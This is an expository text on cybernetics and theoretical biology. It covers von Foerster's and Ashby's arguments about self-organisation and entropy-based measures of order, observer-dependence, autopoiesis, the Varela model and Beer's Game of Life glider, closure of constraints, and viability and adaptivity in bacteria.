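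## Self-organisation: order that depends on an environment and an observer

Crystals and embryos seem to become orderly without anyone arranging them, unlike the thermostat, which an electrician wired, or the homeostat, which could rewire itself only because Ashby built the relays and switches. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), Ashby introduced the term "self-organizing system" in 1947 to show that a machine could obey fixed laws and still change its own organisation. By the early 1960s, he and the physicist Heinz von Foerster were arguing that, strictly speaking, nothing organises itself. Von Foerster based his argument on thermodynamics, and Ashby based his on the definition of a machine.

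### Why an isolated system cannot lower its entropy

In May 1959 von Foerster told a Chicago conference on self-organising systems that no such systems exist. The talk, published in 1960, is the first chapter of von Foerster's *Understanding Understanding* (2003). The argument relies on the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Entropy here measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we observe, and von Foerster treated low entropy as order.

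He imagined a finite universe that exchanges nothing with the outside, and divided it into a system and its environment. If the system becomes more orderly, its entropy falls. The total entropy cannot fall, so the environment's entropy must rise by at least as much, and by more if irreversible processes such as friction occur. A refrigerator, for example, cools its contents only by heating the kitchen.

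One could object that this attributes to the system changes that occur outside it. Von Foerster moved the seal inwards to enclose only the system. With no environment to take up entropy, the system as a whole cannot become more orderly. One region inside it still can, while the rest becomes less orderly, but not if that region is sealed off too. He kept the term "self-organizing system" for systems in constant exchange with an environment that has energy and order available.

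The argument is sound for thermodynamic entropy, but order does not always mean low entropy. If we shake oil and water together in a sealed, insulated jar, they separate into two neat layers, and by the second law the jar's entropy rises as they do. *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* points out that some biological structures form because their formation increases entropy. An isolated system can therefore become more organised in the everyday sense, at least until it reaches equilibrium.

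### Measuring order

Von Foerster wanted a measure of order that would be 0 for complete disorder and 1 for complete order. He took one from Shannon's information theory:

R = 1 − H/Hmax.

H is the entropy of the system's states in bits, and Hmax is the highest entropy those states allow. A system is self-organising while R rises.

Suppose two lamps flicker on and off randomly and independently. Their four patterns are equally likely, so H and Hmax are both 2 bits and R is 0. We now add two more lamps, each wired to copy one of the originals. Four lamps could show 16 patterns, so Hmax rises to 4 bits. Only four of those patterns occur, so H stays at 2 bits and R rises to 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

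A system does not gain order just by getting bigger. R increases only if Hmax grows by a larger percentage than H, which requires the new parts to fit in with the old ones to some extent. Von Foerster considered the example of pouring sand into a bucket, which adds parts without organising anything. The new grains land anywhere, so H rises along with Hmax. If our two extra lamps flickered independently, H would also rise to 4 bits and R would stay at 0.

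Ashby did not accept that growth of this kind counted as self-organisation. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes a 1961 handout in which he argued that Hmax can rise only if somebody redefines the system, so only a fall in H shows self-organisation. His rule prevents us from counting a mere redefinition as self-organisation. If we declared that each of the two original lamps could also turn blue, though neither ever does, Hmax would rise to 3.17 bits and R to 0.37 without any change in the lamps.

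The wired lamps can satisfy Ashby's rule if we count all four from the start. H is 4 bits while they flicker independently, and the wiring reduces it to 2, so R again rises from 0 to 0.5. Counting every part from the start works less well for a growing organism, because nobody can list in advance all the molecules it will take in.

R also does not depend on who or what produced the order, and in this example somebody wired the lamps. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) accepts the same limitation in its own entropy-based measure, comparing it to temperature, which is the same whether a substance was heated from outside or by its own chemical reactions. Ignoring the source is reasonable for a measure of order, but it means a rise in R is not enough to show *self*-organisation.

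### Order from noise

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had written that organisms feed on "negative entropy", taking in order from their surroundings. Von Foerster thought they could also use disorder, and called this principle "order from noise". He illustrated it with a box of magnetic cubes.

Each cube is made of a light, non-magnetic material with a magnetised square glued to every face. The north pole of each square points either outwards or inwards, which allows ten families of cube. Von Foerster put the cubes in a box with tiny glass pebbles, so that the cubes could move easily, and imagined shaking the box.

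If every face of every cube has its north pole outwards, the cubes repel one another and shaking produces no order. If half the cubes instead have one face with its south pole outwards, cubes that happen to meet at opposite poles during shaking stick together, and eventually almost all the cubes form pairs.

To calculate the gain in order, von Foerster divided the box into imaginary cells and considered how the cubes might be distributed among them. If each cell holds n cubes on average, pairing raises R from 0 to about

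1/log₂(en),

where e is about 2.718. With 10 cubes to a cell, R rises to 0.21. With cells ten times larger, and so 100 cubes in each, the same pairing of the same cubes raises it only to 0.12. The amount of order therefore depends on a grid that exists only in the calculation.

In a different family of cubes, the three faces that meet at one corner have their north poles outwards and the three at the opposite corner have their south poles outwards. Von Foerster wrote that shaking them would build an "incredibly ordered structure". He reported no measurements, and the pictures of the box before and after shaking are drawings by the cybernetician Gordon Pask.

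The shaking supplies energy but doesn't determine where the cubes go. The magnets determine which chance contacts last, much as the homeostat's relays determined which random settings it kept. The pattern on the faces came from the person who glued it on. Von Foerster admitted that the example looked almost trivial once he had explained the trick. He compared it with mutation, where random changes also provide the material for selection.

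Noise is also useful because, as he said in the discussion after the talk, a system frozen in one state cannot adapt, and that state may be the wrong one. A high R therefore doesn't guarantee that a system works well.

### Convection cells

The paired cubes stay together after the shaking stops, but other kinds of order last only as long as energy flows through the system. A standard example is a thin layer of fluid between two horizontal plates, with the lower plate kept warmer than the upper one.

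When the temperature difference is small, heat passes through the fluid by conduction and the fluid stays still. Warm fluid near the bottom is lighter than the fluid above it, but its viscosity resists movement, and a small parcel that starts to rise loses its extra heat before it gets far. If the difference is large enough, the parcel remains warmer than its surroundings and keeps rising. Cooler fluid sinks to replace it, warms at the lower plate and rises in turn. The motion grows by positive feedback until friction and the mixing of heat limit it. The fluid then circulates in regular rolls, each about as wide as the layer is deep.

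Physicists summarise the balance in the Rayleigh number,

Ra = gαΔTd³/(νκ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is how much the fluid expands when heated, ΔT is the temperature difference and d is the depth. The viscosity ν and the rate at which heat spreads κ both resist convection. Between rigid plates, rolls begin at a Rayleigh number of about 1,708. Because the depth is cubed, a layer twice as deep needs only an eighth of the temperature difference.

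Suppose the plates are at 310 and 300 kelvin (about 37 and 27 °C). For every 1,000 joules that pass through, the heat brings in 1,000/310, or 3.23, joules per kelvin of entropy and carries out 1,000/300, or 3.33. The difference is the entropy that friction and heat conduction produce inside the fluid. This entropy leaves with the heat, so it doesn't build up in the layer and the rolls can persist. Switching off the heater lets the temperatures even out, and the rolls stop.

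The chemist Ilya Prigogine called such structures "dissipative". They need a flow of energy, but that is not sufficient, because a layer below the threshold also lets out more entropy than it takes in and forms no rolls. The heater doesn't specify the rolls, since it warms the whole plate evenly. Their size depends mainly on the depth of the layer, and small chance movements can determine which way each one turns. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* notes that some researchers reserve "self-organisation" for processes far from equilibrium, which would include the rolls and exclude the magnetic cubes.

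### Ashby's argument that no machine reorganises itself

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, reached his conclusion without using thermodynamics. According to Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, Ashby accepted systems whose separate parts become joined, but objected to the idea that a machine could change by itself from behaving badly to behaving well.

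Ashby used a machine's "organisation" to mean the rule that takes each of its states to the next, which we can write as x(t+1) = f(x(t)). Suppose we try to let the machine change this rule by having its current state select which of several rules to apply. Each present state still leads to exactly one next state, so the selection and the selected rules together amount to a single rule, g, which never changes.

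Suppose the thermostat with the backwards switch also has a clock that reverses the wiring at noon. If the clock is part of the system, one rule covers the whole day: heat a warm room before noon and a cold room after it. If the clock is outside the system, the clock changed the thermostat. One rule also covers a computer program that edits its own text, because the text is part of the computer's state and the processor follows the same instruction set throughout.

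Ashby concluded that a machine S can at most appear to organise itself, and only when it is coupled to another machine, x. S then changes, but the rule governing the combined machine, S + x, stays the same. This also explains how he could have coined the term "self-organising" fifteen years earlier. The homeostat's magnets change their behaviour when its switches move, but the magnets and switches together follow one rule.

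The argument is valid, but it follows from a definition, so we can't infer from it how often order arises in nature. In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts that most people who talk about self-organisation mean a change of rule in this sense. The argument is still useful because it requires anyone who describes a system as reorganising itself to identify the part that changes and the part that changes it.

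Berrisford applies it to people, arguing that tennis players who agree on a new rule have stepped outside the match to do so, and that a single action belongs to one system or the other. Court rulings are harder to divide in this way, because a judge's decision in one case may also change the law that applies to the next.

### Does every system select?

In the same period Ashby made a seemingly opposite claim. Principia Cybernetica Web quotes him as arguing that every determinate system selects among its states as it settles, because it leaves some and stays in others. The table gives a rule for a system with eight states.

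| State now | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If all eight states are equally likely at the start, H is 3 bits. After one step, H is 1.81 bits. After two steps, the system is in either state 3 or state 6, each with probability one half, so H is 1 bit and R has risen from 0 to 0.67. The rule stayed the same throughout, and nobody chose the two remaining states.

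If 1 instead leads to 2, 2 to 3 and so on, with 8 leading back to 1, the system is just as determinate, but it never settles and H stays at 3 bits. The chaotic systems that Shalizi cited against Ashby never settle either. They are Hamiltonian systems, which are idealised mechanical systems without friction.

Gershenson and Heylighen give the general condition in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* Entropy can never fall if, for every state, the probabilities of reaching it from each state, including itself, add up to 1. In the table, the total is 3 for states 3 and 6 and 0 for states 1, 4, 5 and 8, so some states gain probability at the expense of others. In the cycle, every total is 1, so entropy cannot fall.

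This is a serious problem for Ashby's claim, because he made it about isolated systems. Classical mechanics treats a completely isolated collection of particles as a Hamiltonian system, in which two different starting states never merge into one. A marble settles at the bottom of a bowl because friction passes its energy to the bowl and the air. If we include every particle of the bowl and the air, different starting positions still lead to different final states. The marble can settle only because it is part of a larger system, which is close to what von Foerster had argued.

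Ashby also expected such systems to develop organisms adapted to their environments. Showing that a system settles into a stable state is not enough to show this. The marble is stable at the bottom of the bowl, and if "adapted" means only "stable", any object at rest is adapted.

### One system under several descriptions

The amount of order in the magnetic cubes depended on the size of the imaginary cells. Gershenson and Heylighen show that a change of description can even turn a gain in order into a loss. Their example has four abstract states, which we can picture as the compartments of a mouse's cage.

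| Compartment | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Left front | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Left back | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Right front | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Right back | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Three observers record different things about the same mouse.

| What the observer records | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| The exact compartment | 1.72 bits | 1.97 bits |
| Left or right only | 1.00 bit | 0.97 bits |
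| Front or back only | 0.72 bits | 1.00 bit |

The observer who records left or right finds slightly more order than before and the other two find less, though all three are correct.

Gershenson and Heylighen find the same conflict in a simulated swarm. At first the animals are scattered and motionless, so their positions are disordered and their velocities perfectly ordered. As they gather, they move at varying speeds, so their positions become more ordered and their velocities less ordered.

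Convection presents a similar difficulty, because this textbook case of self-organisation can be described as a loss of order. Before the rolls form, an observer who checks whether the fluid at one point is rising, sinking or still will always find it still. If the experiment is repeated many times and, once the rolls have formed, the fluid at that point is rising in half the runs and sinking in the others, H rises from 0 to 1 bit and R falls from 1 to 0.37.

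Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of observing systems, not a class of systems. They add that any dynamical system can count as self-organising if the observer chooses a suitable purpose and level of description. They borrow Stafford Beer's example of ice cream taken out of the freezer, which becomes disorganised for anybody who wants to eat it, although it is approaching equilibrium with the room.

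The mouse example supports their conclusion better than the ice cream example does. Beer's example shows that people have preferences about ice cream, but those preferences do not affect whether its entropy rises as it melts. In the mouse example, the choice of variables does change the answer, although once an observer has chosen them, the direction of the change is a matter of fact.

Gershenson and Heylighen suggest choosing the description that leaves the least uncertainty about what happens next. That cannot be the only requirement, because an observer who recorded only that the mouse was somewhere in the cage would have no uncertainty.

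Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, prefer complexity to entropy as the measure. Some magnetic materials at low temperature have very low entropy but no discernible organisation, while living organisms are highly organised but never have low entropy. By complexity they mean the amount of information about a process needed to predict its future as well as possible. In Shalizi's *Self-Organization* (1997), a process that receives only constant or purely random input is self-organising if its complexity rises over time.

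This definition can give a definite answer for real data, and it fits convection better. Predicting a still layer takes almost no information, whereas predicting the flow in a layer with rolls requires knowing where the rolls are and which way they turn. The restriction on input also rules out cases in which the environment supplies the pattern. But embryos and pupils receive input that is neither constant nor random, and Shalizi admits to having only the vaguest idea of how to separate their self-organisation from the organisation their surroundings supply.

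### Second-order cybernetics

If the result depends on the observer's choices, a complete account might have to include the observer. In 1974 von Foerster distinguished first-order cybernetics, which studies observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, which studies observing systems. Scott (2004), in *Second-order Cybernetics*, describes the latter as cybernetics applied to its own workings. A first-order study of the heated room would cover the thermostat, heater and air, while a second-order study would also cover the engineer who decided that these made up the system, and how that decision affected the results.

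Von Foerster liked to tell a story about Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. A Polish psychologist repeated the experiment but removed the bell's clapper without telling the assistant. The assistant stepped forward and swung the silent bell, and the dog salivated. Von Foerster concluded that the ringing had been a stimulus for Pavlov but not for the dog. Researchers who included the experimenters in their account might have noticed sooner that the dog could also see the assistant approaching.

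The modest part of this programme was not new. Ashby had always treated a system as a set of variables chosen by an observer, and Scott agrees that the early cyberneticians already had the distinction in mind. The more ambitious claim is that all knowledge, including scientific knowledge, is an observer's construction. It is hard to say what could prove this theory wrong, because a defender can attribute a failed prediction to the observer's way of looking. Describing that observer requires another observer, so the defender can make the same argument again.

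A theory that includes an observer can still be testable. Suppose we put a thermometer at 20 °C into a cup of water at 60 °C, and the thermometer needs a tenth as much heat as the water to warm by one degree. Ignoring losses to the air, both settle at 56.4 °C. Someone who ignored the thermometer's effect would take this as the water's original temperature and expect a second thermometer to show 56.4 °C too. Someone who accounted for the effect would predict that adding an identical thermometer, also at 20 °C, would lower the reading to 53.3 °C. Adding the second thermometer tests both predictions. The objection therefore applies to second-order theories that leave the observer's influence unspecified, and much less to those that state what the observer does and how large the effect should be.

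In the 1959 talk, von Foerster argued against the idea that the world exists only in the observer's mind. He imagined a businessman in a bowler hat who believes that he alone is real. The people this man imagines could each believe the same, which would make him a figment of their imagination. Von Foerster escaped the paradox by postulating a real world, which he described as a consistent frame of reference for at least two observers.

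This does not refute the businessman, since an imaginary person's belief that he is real doesn't make him real. Agreement between observers is still a workable standard. The three people watching the mouse disagree about whether order has increased, but each can reproduce the others' figures if they exchange their records of the exact compartments.

The choice of boundary is harder to settle by comparing records. Von Foerster noted that many systems "do not come wrapped in a skin", so an observer looking for self-organisation may have to try one region after another. A living cell, however, makes its own membrane. Maturana and Varela, both visitors to von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois, started their theory of life from this fact.

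## Autonomy as self-maintenance: autopoiesis and closure

A bacterium takes in sugar and uses it to make, among other things, the fatty molecules of its membrane. The membrane holds the bacterium's enzymes and nutrients close enough together to react. If the membrane bursts, the contents drift apart and the reactions stop. If the reactions stop first, nothing replaces the molecules that the membrane loses, and it eventually falls apart.

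The Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela thought this circle was what made the bacterium alive. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which take part in the network that produced them and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist. In a bacterium, for example, the enzymes take part in the network, and the membrane separates it from its surroundings.

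The definition leaves out reproduction, because a thing has to exist before it can reproduce, and some living things, such as mules, usually can't. Varela and colleagues called a system "allopoietic" if it produces something other than itself, as a car factory does. Their own example was the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Some of those proteins become part of new ribosomes, but a ribosome doesn't assemble itself.

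They also distinguished a system's organisation from its structure. The organisation is the set of relations that make it a system of its kind, while the structure is the particular components it has at the moment and how they are arranged. A bacterium that gradually replaces all its molecules changes its structure and keeps its organisation. If we boil it, most of the atoms are still there but the organisation has gone. (Ashby's "organisation" was something else, the fixed rule that a machine follows.)

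### Closed organisation and open supply

A set of processes has organisational closure when each process depends on others in the set and helps to sustain others in it. "Closed" describes this pattern of dependence, and material can still cross the membrane. Sugar enters the bacterium and waste leaves, but the sugar doesn't determine which enzymes the bacterium builds from it.

The closed organisation needs the open flow. Membranes leak and proteins break down, so the bacterium has to keep rebuilding them, and by von Foerster's argument from the second law, it could not do this for long in isolation. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, credit the psychologist Jean Piaget with combining the two ideas in 1967. Rocha (1996), in *Eigenbehavior and Symbols*, writes that such a system is also open to information, since its surroundings can lead it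 to change its structure.

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a new direction. A change in the surrounding chemicals may trigger a tumble, but only because the bacterium has receptors and a motor that respond in this way. The same chemicals would not make a yeast cell tumble. The bacterium also eats the sugar around it and leaves waste behind, which changes what it will meet next. Structural coupling is the history of such mutual changes between a self-maintaining system and its environment. This causation is circular, but it does not require a target like a thermostat's setting.

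### The 1974 model and its missing rule

To show the idea at work in something simpler than a cell, Varela and colleagues wrote a computer model of particles moving at random on a square grid. Most are substrate (S), and a few are catalysts (K). The third type, links (L), appears only through a reaction. There are three reactions:

- Production: K + 2S → K + L. A catalyst turns two neighbouring substrate particles into a link.
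- Bonding: L + L → L–L. Links join into chains, and a chain may close into a ring.
- Decay: L → 2S. Any link, free or bonded, may fall apart into substrate.

Suppose a ring of links closes around a catalyst. Substrate can pass through the ring, but catalysts and free links cannot, so new links accumulate inside. When a link in the ring decays and leaves a gap, a free link may drift into the gap and bond there. The ring thus keeps nearby the links that repair it.

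Repair is slow because it depends on several random movements, so the model works only if decay is slow too. *Autopoiesis* puts the limit on decay at a probability of about 0.01 per link per step, and says that a ring with any space inside needs roughly ten links. At that rate of decay, a ring of ten has a 9.6 per cent chance of losing at least one link in any step and a ring of thirty has a 26 per cent chance, so larger rings break faster than they can be repaired.

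Over twenty years later, Barry McMullin tried to program the model again from the published description. McMullin (1997) found significant discrepancies between the paper's algorithm and its results. With Varela's help he obtained some of the original FORTRAN IV code and found an unpublished rule in it. McMullin and Varela (1997) called this rule "chain-based bond inhibition" and reported that the model needs it to produce autopoiesis.

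The rule restricts bonding between links that lie next to an existing chain. Von Kamp (2002) explains in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* that without the rule, the free links inside the ring tend to bond to one another. Bonded links cannot move, so none of them can then reach a gap.

So the original runs were probably genuine, but the three reactions alone were not enough to produce them. This weakens the model as a demonstration of how easily autopoiesis can arise, but it does not weaken the definition the model was meant to illustrate.

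Von Kamp raises a broader objection, that nothing in the model produces the catalyst. The catalyst also never decays, so it never needs replacing. The 1974 paper ends with a six-point key for identifying autopoietic systems, and the last point makes an exception for permanent components needed to produce others. Von Kamp argues that this exception contradicts the circularity central to the definition, and concludes that the model's cells are not autopoietic. This seems right if we take the definition literally. In the model, a permanent catalyst keeps the membrane in repair, whereas a bacterium also has to make its enzymes.

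Varela and colleagues also suggested a chemical version, a fatty bubble whose membrane molecules form only under the conditions inside it. Chemists have since made clusters of fatty molecules that reproduce themselves, and von Kamp mentions a 1993 claim that these were alive.

### The glider

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer chose an even smaller case, where one can check every process. It comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, an on-cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. An off-cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

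A glider has five cells on in a three-by-three square: the whole bottom row, the right-hand cell of the middle row and the middle cell of the top row. At the next step, the top cell and the bottom left cell turn off because each has only one on-neighbour. The left-hand cell of the middle row and the cell just below the middle of the bottom row turn on because each has three. The other three original cells stay on. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell further down and one cell to the right, made up of a different set of cells.

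Beer counts the 17 off-cells that touch the glider's five on-cells as its boundary. These cells act partly like a membrane. Every neighbour of an on-cell is either another on-cell or a boundary cell, so in a single step the surroundings can alter only the boundary cells.

Each process in this analysis is one application of the rule to a cell and its neighbours, which turns the cell on or off or leaves it unchanged. One process enables another if its result is among the cells the other responds to. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul drew the full network for a glider in any surroundings it can survive. It has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Of these processes, 320 help to enable others and form the closed network. The other 32 concern "waste", cells the glider leaves behind as it moves.

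Whether the glider survives depends on its surroundings. If a single extra cell is turned on two places above the glider's top cell, no boundary cell gains enough neighbours to turn on, and the glider continues. If the extra cell is instead two places to the right of the bottom right cell, two boundary cells turn on, and the result is a clump of seven cells rather than a glider.

Beer and colleagues counted every case of this kind, using surroundings two layers deep. They found that only about one in 786 arrangements containing a glider still has it at the next step. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer likewise finds that almost all the gliders present by chance in a random grid are destroyed immediately. In an empty grid, a glider lasts forever. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) analysed structural coupling just as exhaustively for small grids, listing how glider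 and environment can each change the other and every "life" that a glider can lead as a result.

The test may be too easy to pass. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that a block also qualifies. A block is a square of four on-cells that never changes, which makes it look more like a stone than an organism.

Montévil and Mossio observe, however, that the parts of a rock don't dissolve when the rock breaks. The parts of a block do, because a cell that is on by itself turns off at the next step. If we switch off one cell of a block, the other three switch it back on. The block's parts therefore depend on one another, but the block needs no food and does no work, and nothing in it wears out. The Game of Life can show what closure is, but not how a closed system gets the energy and materials to maintain itself.

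### From autopoiesis to closure of constraints

Varela came to see autopoiesis as one kind of autonomy. In a 1979 book, he called a system autonomous if its processes depend on one another in a closed network and make it a recognisable unit, whether or not they produce physical components. A nervous system qualifies because each neuron's activity depends on the activity of others, even though neurons don't produce one another. *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* describes the contrast Varela drew between systems that outsiders can control and systems whose control results from their own constitution. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) traced living identities to several kinds of closure.

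The wider definition is too broad unless we say what sort of dependence counts. Rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea, and seawater evaporates to form the clouds that bring rain. Each stage depends on the others, but few people would call the water cycle autonomous. Montévil and Mossio make this criticism of autopoiesis itself. They say it doesn't specify which constituents form the circle or how the circle differs from any other chain of transformations.

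The biologist Robert Rosen had already proposed an answer. In Aristotle's terms, the flour in a bakery is the material cause of the bread, and the baker and oven, which turn the flour into bread, are efficient causes. Rosen held that a system is an organism if and only if it is "closed to efficient causation", meaning that it produces all its own efficient causes. A bakery would qualify only if it also produced its bakers and ovens, though the flour could still come from outside. In *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems* (2003), Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis argued that autopoietic systems are a subset of the systems Rosen described.

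Montévil and Mossio take over this distinction but find Rosen too abstract, because it is often hard to tell what the efficient causes in a real organism are. They replace them with constraints. For a process that turns A into B, something is a constraint over a given period if it meets two conditions:

- It makes a difference to how A turns into B.
- In the respects that matter to the process, it stays the same throughout that period.

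A slope is a constraint on a ball that rolls down it because it directs the ball without being changed. But the rolling does nothing to maintain the slope. In closure of constraints, each constraint in a set depends on at least one of the others for its existence and helps maintain at least one of them.

The heart and the blood vessels are an example. The vessels direct the blood, and over the few seconds of a circuit their walls barely change in ways that affect its flow. Over months, cells have to repair those walls, using oxygen and food that arrive only because the heart is pumping. The heart's muscle in turn gets its oxygen through the vessels. Each acts as a constraint over seconds, but over months it is the product of processes that depend on the other.

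In the water cycle, by contrast, the cloud turns into the rain, so it is the material of the next stage and not a constraint that stays the same while directing it. The thermostat does constrain the heating, but it fails because heating the room doesn't rebuild the thermostat.

The definition also accounts for the flow of energy, which the Game of Life leaves out. Montévil and Mossio draw on Stuart Kauffman's point that getting useful work out of energy takes a constraint, such as the cylinder that makes expanding gas push a piston. Unlike a steam engine, whose cylinder comes from a factory, an organism has to use some of the work it gets to rebuild the constraints that made the work possible.

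### A flame, a hurricane, a virus and a firm

A candle flame melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns, and the heat melts more wax. The rising hot air also draws in fresh oxygen. So the flame maintains some of the conditions it needs. However, its edge is only the place where vapour meets oxygen, so it has no boundary made of parts it has produced. It also uses up the wick and wax that keep it in place. The flame is therefore not autopoietic, and at best it meets a small part of the requirements for closure of constraints.

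A hurricane is harder to classify. Warm, damp air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, and the air rises faster. Surface pressure falls, which draws in more damp air, and the stronger wind evaporates more water. *Exploring Constraint* puts tornadoes and whirlpools in the same class as convection cells, and a hurricane belongs there too. It has no membrane, so it is not autopoietic. The spiral inflow and the ring of rising air around the eye are probably one circulation under two descriptions, because neither persists for a time while being rebuilt by the other, as the heart and the vessels do. Somebody who divided up the flow differently might argue that they are two constraints that maintain each other.

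A virus has a clear boundary, usually a protein shell, but the infected cell's ribosomes make the proteins for it. The virus therefore fails the fifth point of the 1974 key, which requires a system's own components to produce its boundary. Outside a cell, the particle has no metabolism. We could count the virus and the infected cell as one system, which might have closure for a while, but the cell would supply nearly all of it.

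A firm pays its staff out of what they earn for it, repairs its machines and replaces people who leave. But it doesn't produce the people, who exist independently of it. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this difficulty by treating communications, not people, as the components of social systems, since one communication does lead to another. That makes "production" much looser than it is in a cell. Varela's wider notion of autonomy suits a firm better. So does closure of constraints, because budgets, contracts and machines direct the work, and the work earns the money to maintain them. A firm also needs courts and suppliers that it doesn't maintain, but a heart likewise needs oxygen that it doesn't make. The main doubt is how much of its own upkeep a system must provide, which nobody has specified.

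### Vagueness, measurement and the observer

Even people who like the theory have trouble with its vocabulary. In the periodical *The Observer*, a correspondent named Barry asked for help identifying the organisation and boundary of each pattern in the Game of Life, and deciding whether it is autopoietic. Von Kamp notes that the definition of autopoiesis never mentions a boundary, while two points of the key depend on one. Gaul (2024), in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean automata*, says that theorists have developed the ideas mostly in words. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, list eight kinds of closure, and complain that people also confuse closure with feedback loops, self-organisation and recursive algorithms.

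The reply is that precise versions now exist. Once we accept Beer's definition of a process, his network for the glider leaves nothing to interpretation, and the test for constraints distinguishes the heart from the thermostat. Rubin and colleagues propose that the various accounts share a circle of efficient causes, much as Rosen thought. They also suggest, as an interpretation rather than a theorem, that no algorithm can fully describe such a circle. Anyone who accepts Beer's analysis will find that hard to believe, since a two-line rule determines everything a glider does. Rubin and colleagues could answer that the glider only simulates closure, and this dispute matters for whether software could ever qualify.

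Measurement is a more serious problem. A pattern with five on-cells needed a network of 5,912 links. Von Kamp reported in 2002 that the simplest known bacteria need 265 to 350 protein-coding genes in the laboratory, and that the functions of about 100 of these were unknown. Nobody can draw all the links between processes without knowing what the processes are.

*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) offers a partial solution. It represents a system as a graph, with an arrow from each process to every process it enables, and looks for cycles. It also provides mathematical tools for comparing the cycles in different graphs, so a biologist could compare two organisms without a complete map of either. It drops the distinction between constraints and processes, on the grounds that constraints also change given enough time.

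It defines a system as closed if each process is generated by another in the system and helps to generate another, and infers that no process could continue without all the rest. This does not follow from the definition. Suppose A and B generate each other, as do C and D, but neither pair contributes to the other. All four processes meet the definition, yet A and B would continue if C and D stopped. The inference would require at least that every process help to generate every other, directly or through other processes.

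More recent work has mostly been on models. Gaul's (2025) thesis, *Biological Organisation and Viability*, extends the analysis of the glider to a larger family of grids, in which a cell can respond to neighbours further away, and then to a version with continuous space. It also works backwards from the organisation of a pattern to rules under which the pattern would exist. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024) build on Rosen's approach to model how a system could come to make and interpret its own symbols, as a cell does with its genes. These methods are exact because the researchers know all the rules of the worlds they study, whereas biologists have to discover the links by experiment.

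The last objection is that closure depends on the observer. Beer and colleagues concede part of this. They say that a glider has ceased to exist if anything disrupts its organisation, even if a glider reappears immediately afterwards, and they accept that a more lenient rule would give different counts. The same choice arises for the damaged block, which has three cells for one step and then becomes a block again. We could say that it survived, or that it died and an identical block replaced it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes two alternatives to the strict rule, in which a thing persists either as long as it could still regain closure or as long as it has closure of any kind, even if its organisation has changed.

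Observers do have a choice here, but a narrower one than von Foerster's observers had, who could draw the boundary of a system wherever they liked. Montévil and Mossio use closure to find the boundary by identifying which constraints maintain one another, and experiments can test the result. A bacterium's metabolism fails if we puncture its membrane but continues if we move the bacterium to another glass dish. Observers may still disagree about exactly when the punctured bacterium died, but the experiments show that the membrane, and not the dish, was part of what kept it alive.

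## Viability and adaptivity: how self-maintaining systems regulate their exchange with the environment

A well-fed bacterium and a starving one both make their own enzymes and membrane, so both count as autopoietic until the starving one dies. Di Paolo (2005) objected in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that an all-or-nothing property like this can't explain why one living state is better for the system than another.

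A simulation by Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, quantifies the difference. Their bacterium starts with a reserve of 1, loses 0.05 at each step and gains 0.2 whenever it reaches a nutrient, up to a maximum of 1. It dies when the reserve reaches 0. Without food, a bacterium with a reserve of 0.9 dies after 18 steps, and one with a reserve of 0.15 dies after three.

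The viability region of a system is the set of states in which it continues to exist. Here, those are the states in which every reserve is above 0. Ashby's essential variables had limits of this kind, and the "good set" of Virgo and colleagues is similar, except that an observer may choose it freely. Real organisms rarely have such a simple region, because the limit on one variable depends on the others. For example, a person survives longer without water in cool air than in desert heat.

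### Adaptivity

Di Paolo's remedy was to add another property, adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect that it is moving towards the edge of its viability region and turn back before it gets there. It only has to do this when it is close enough to the edge for the movement to matter.

To be adaptive, a system must not only survive but also respond differently when it is moving towards the limits of its viability than when it is moving away from them. A dormant bacterial spore can survive years of drought because its coat is thick, but it does nothing about the drought. The homeostat does respond to disturbances, but its switches ignore which way a magnet is moving.

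*E. coli* seems to do this when it swims up a sugar gradient. It is too short to compare the sugar at its two ends reliably, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. Each tumble points it in a random direction, but it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so its runs up the gradient last longer. If it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last two seconds up the gradient and one second down, then one run each way takes it 40 micrometres up and 20 down, a net gain of 20 micrometres in three seconds.

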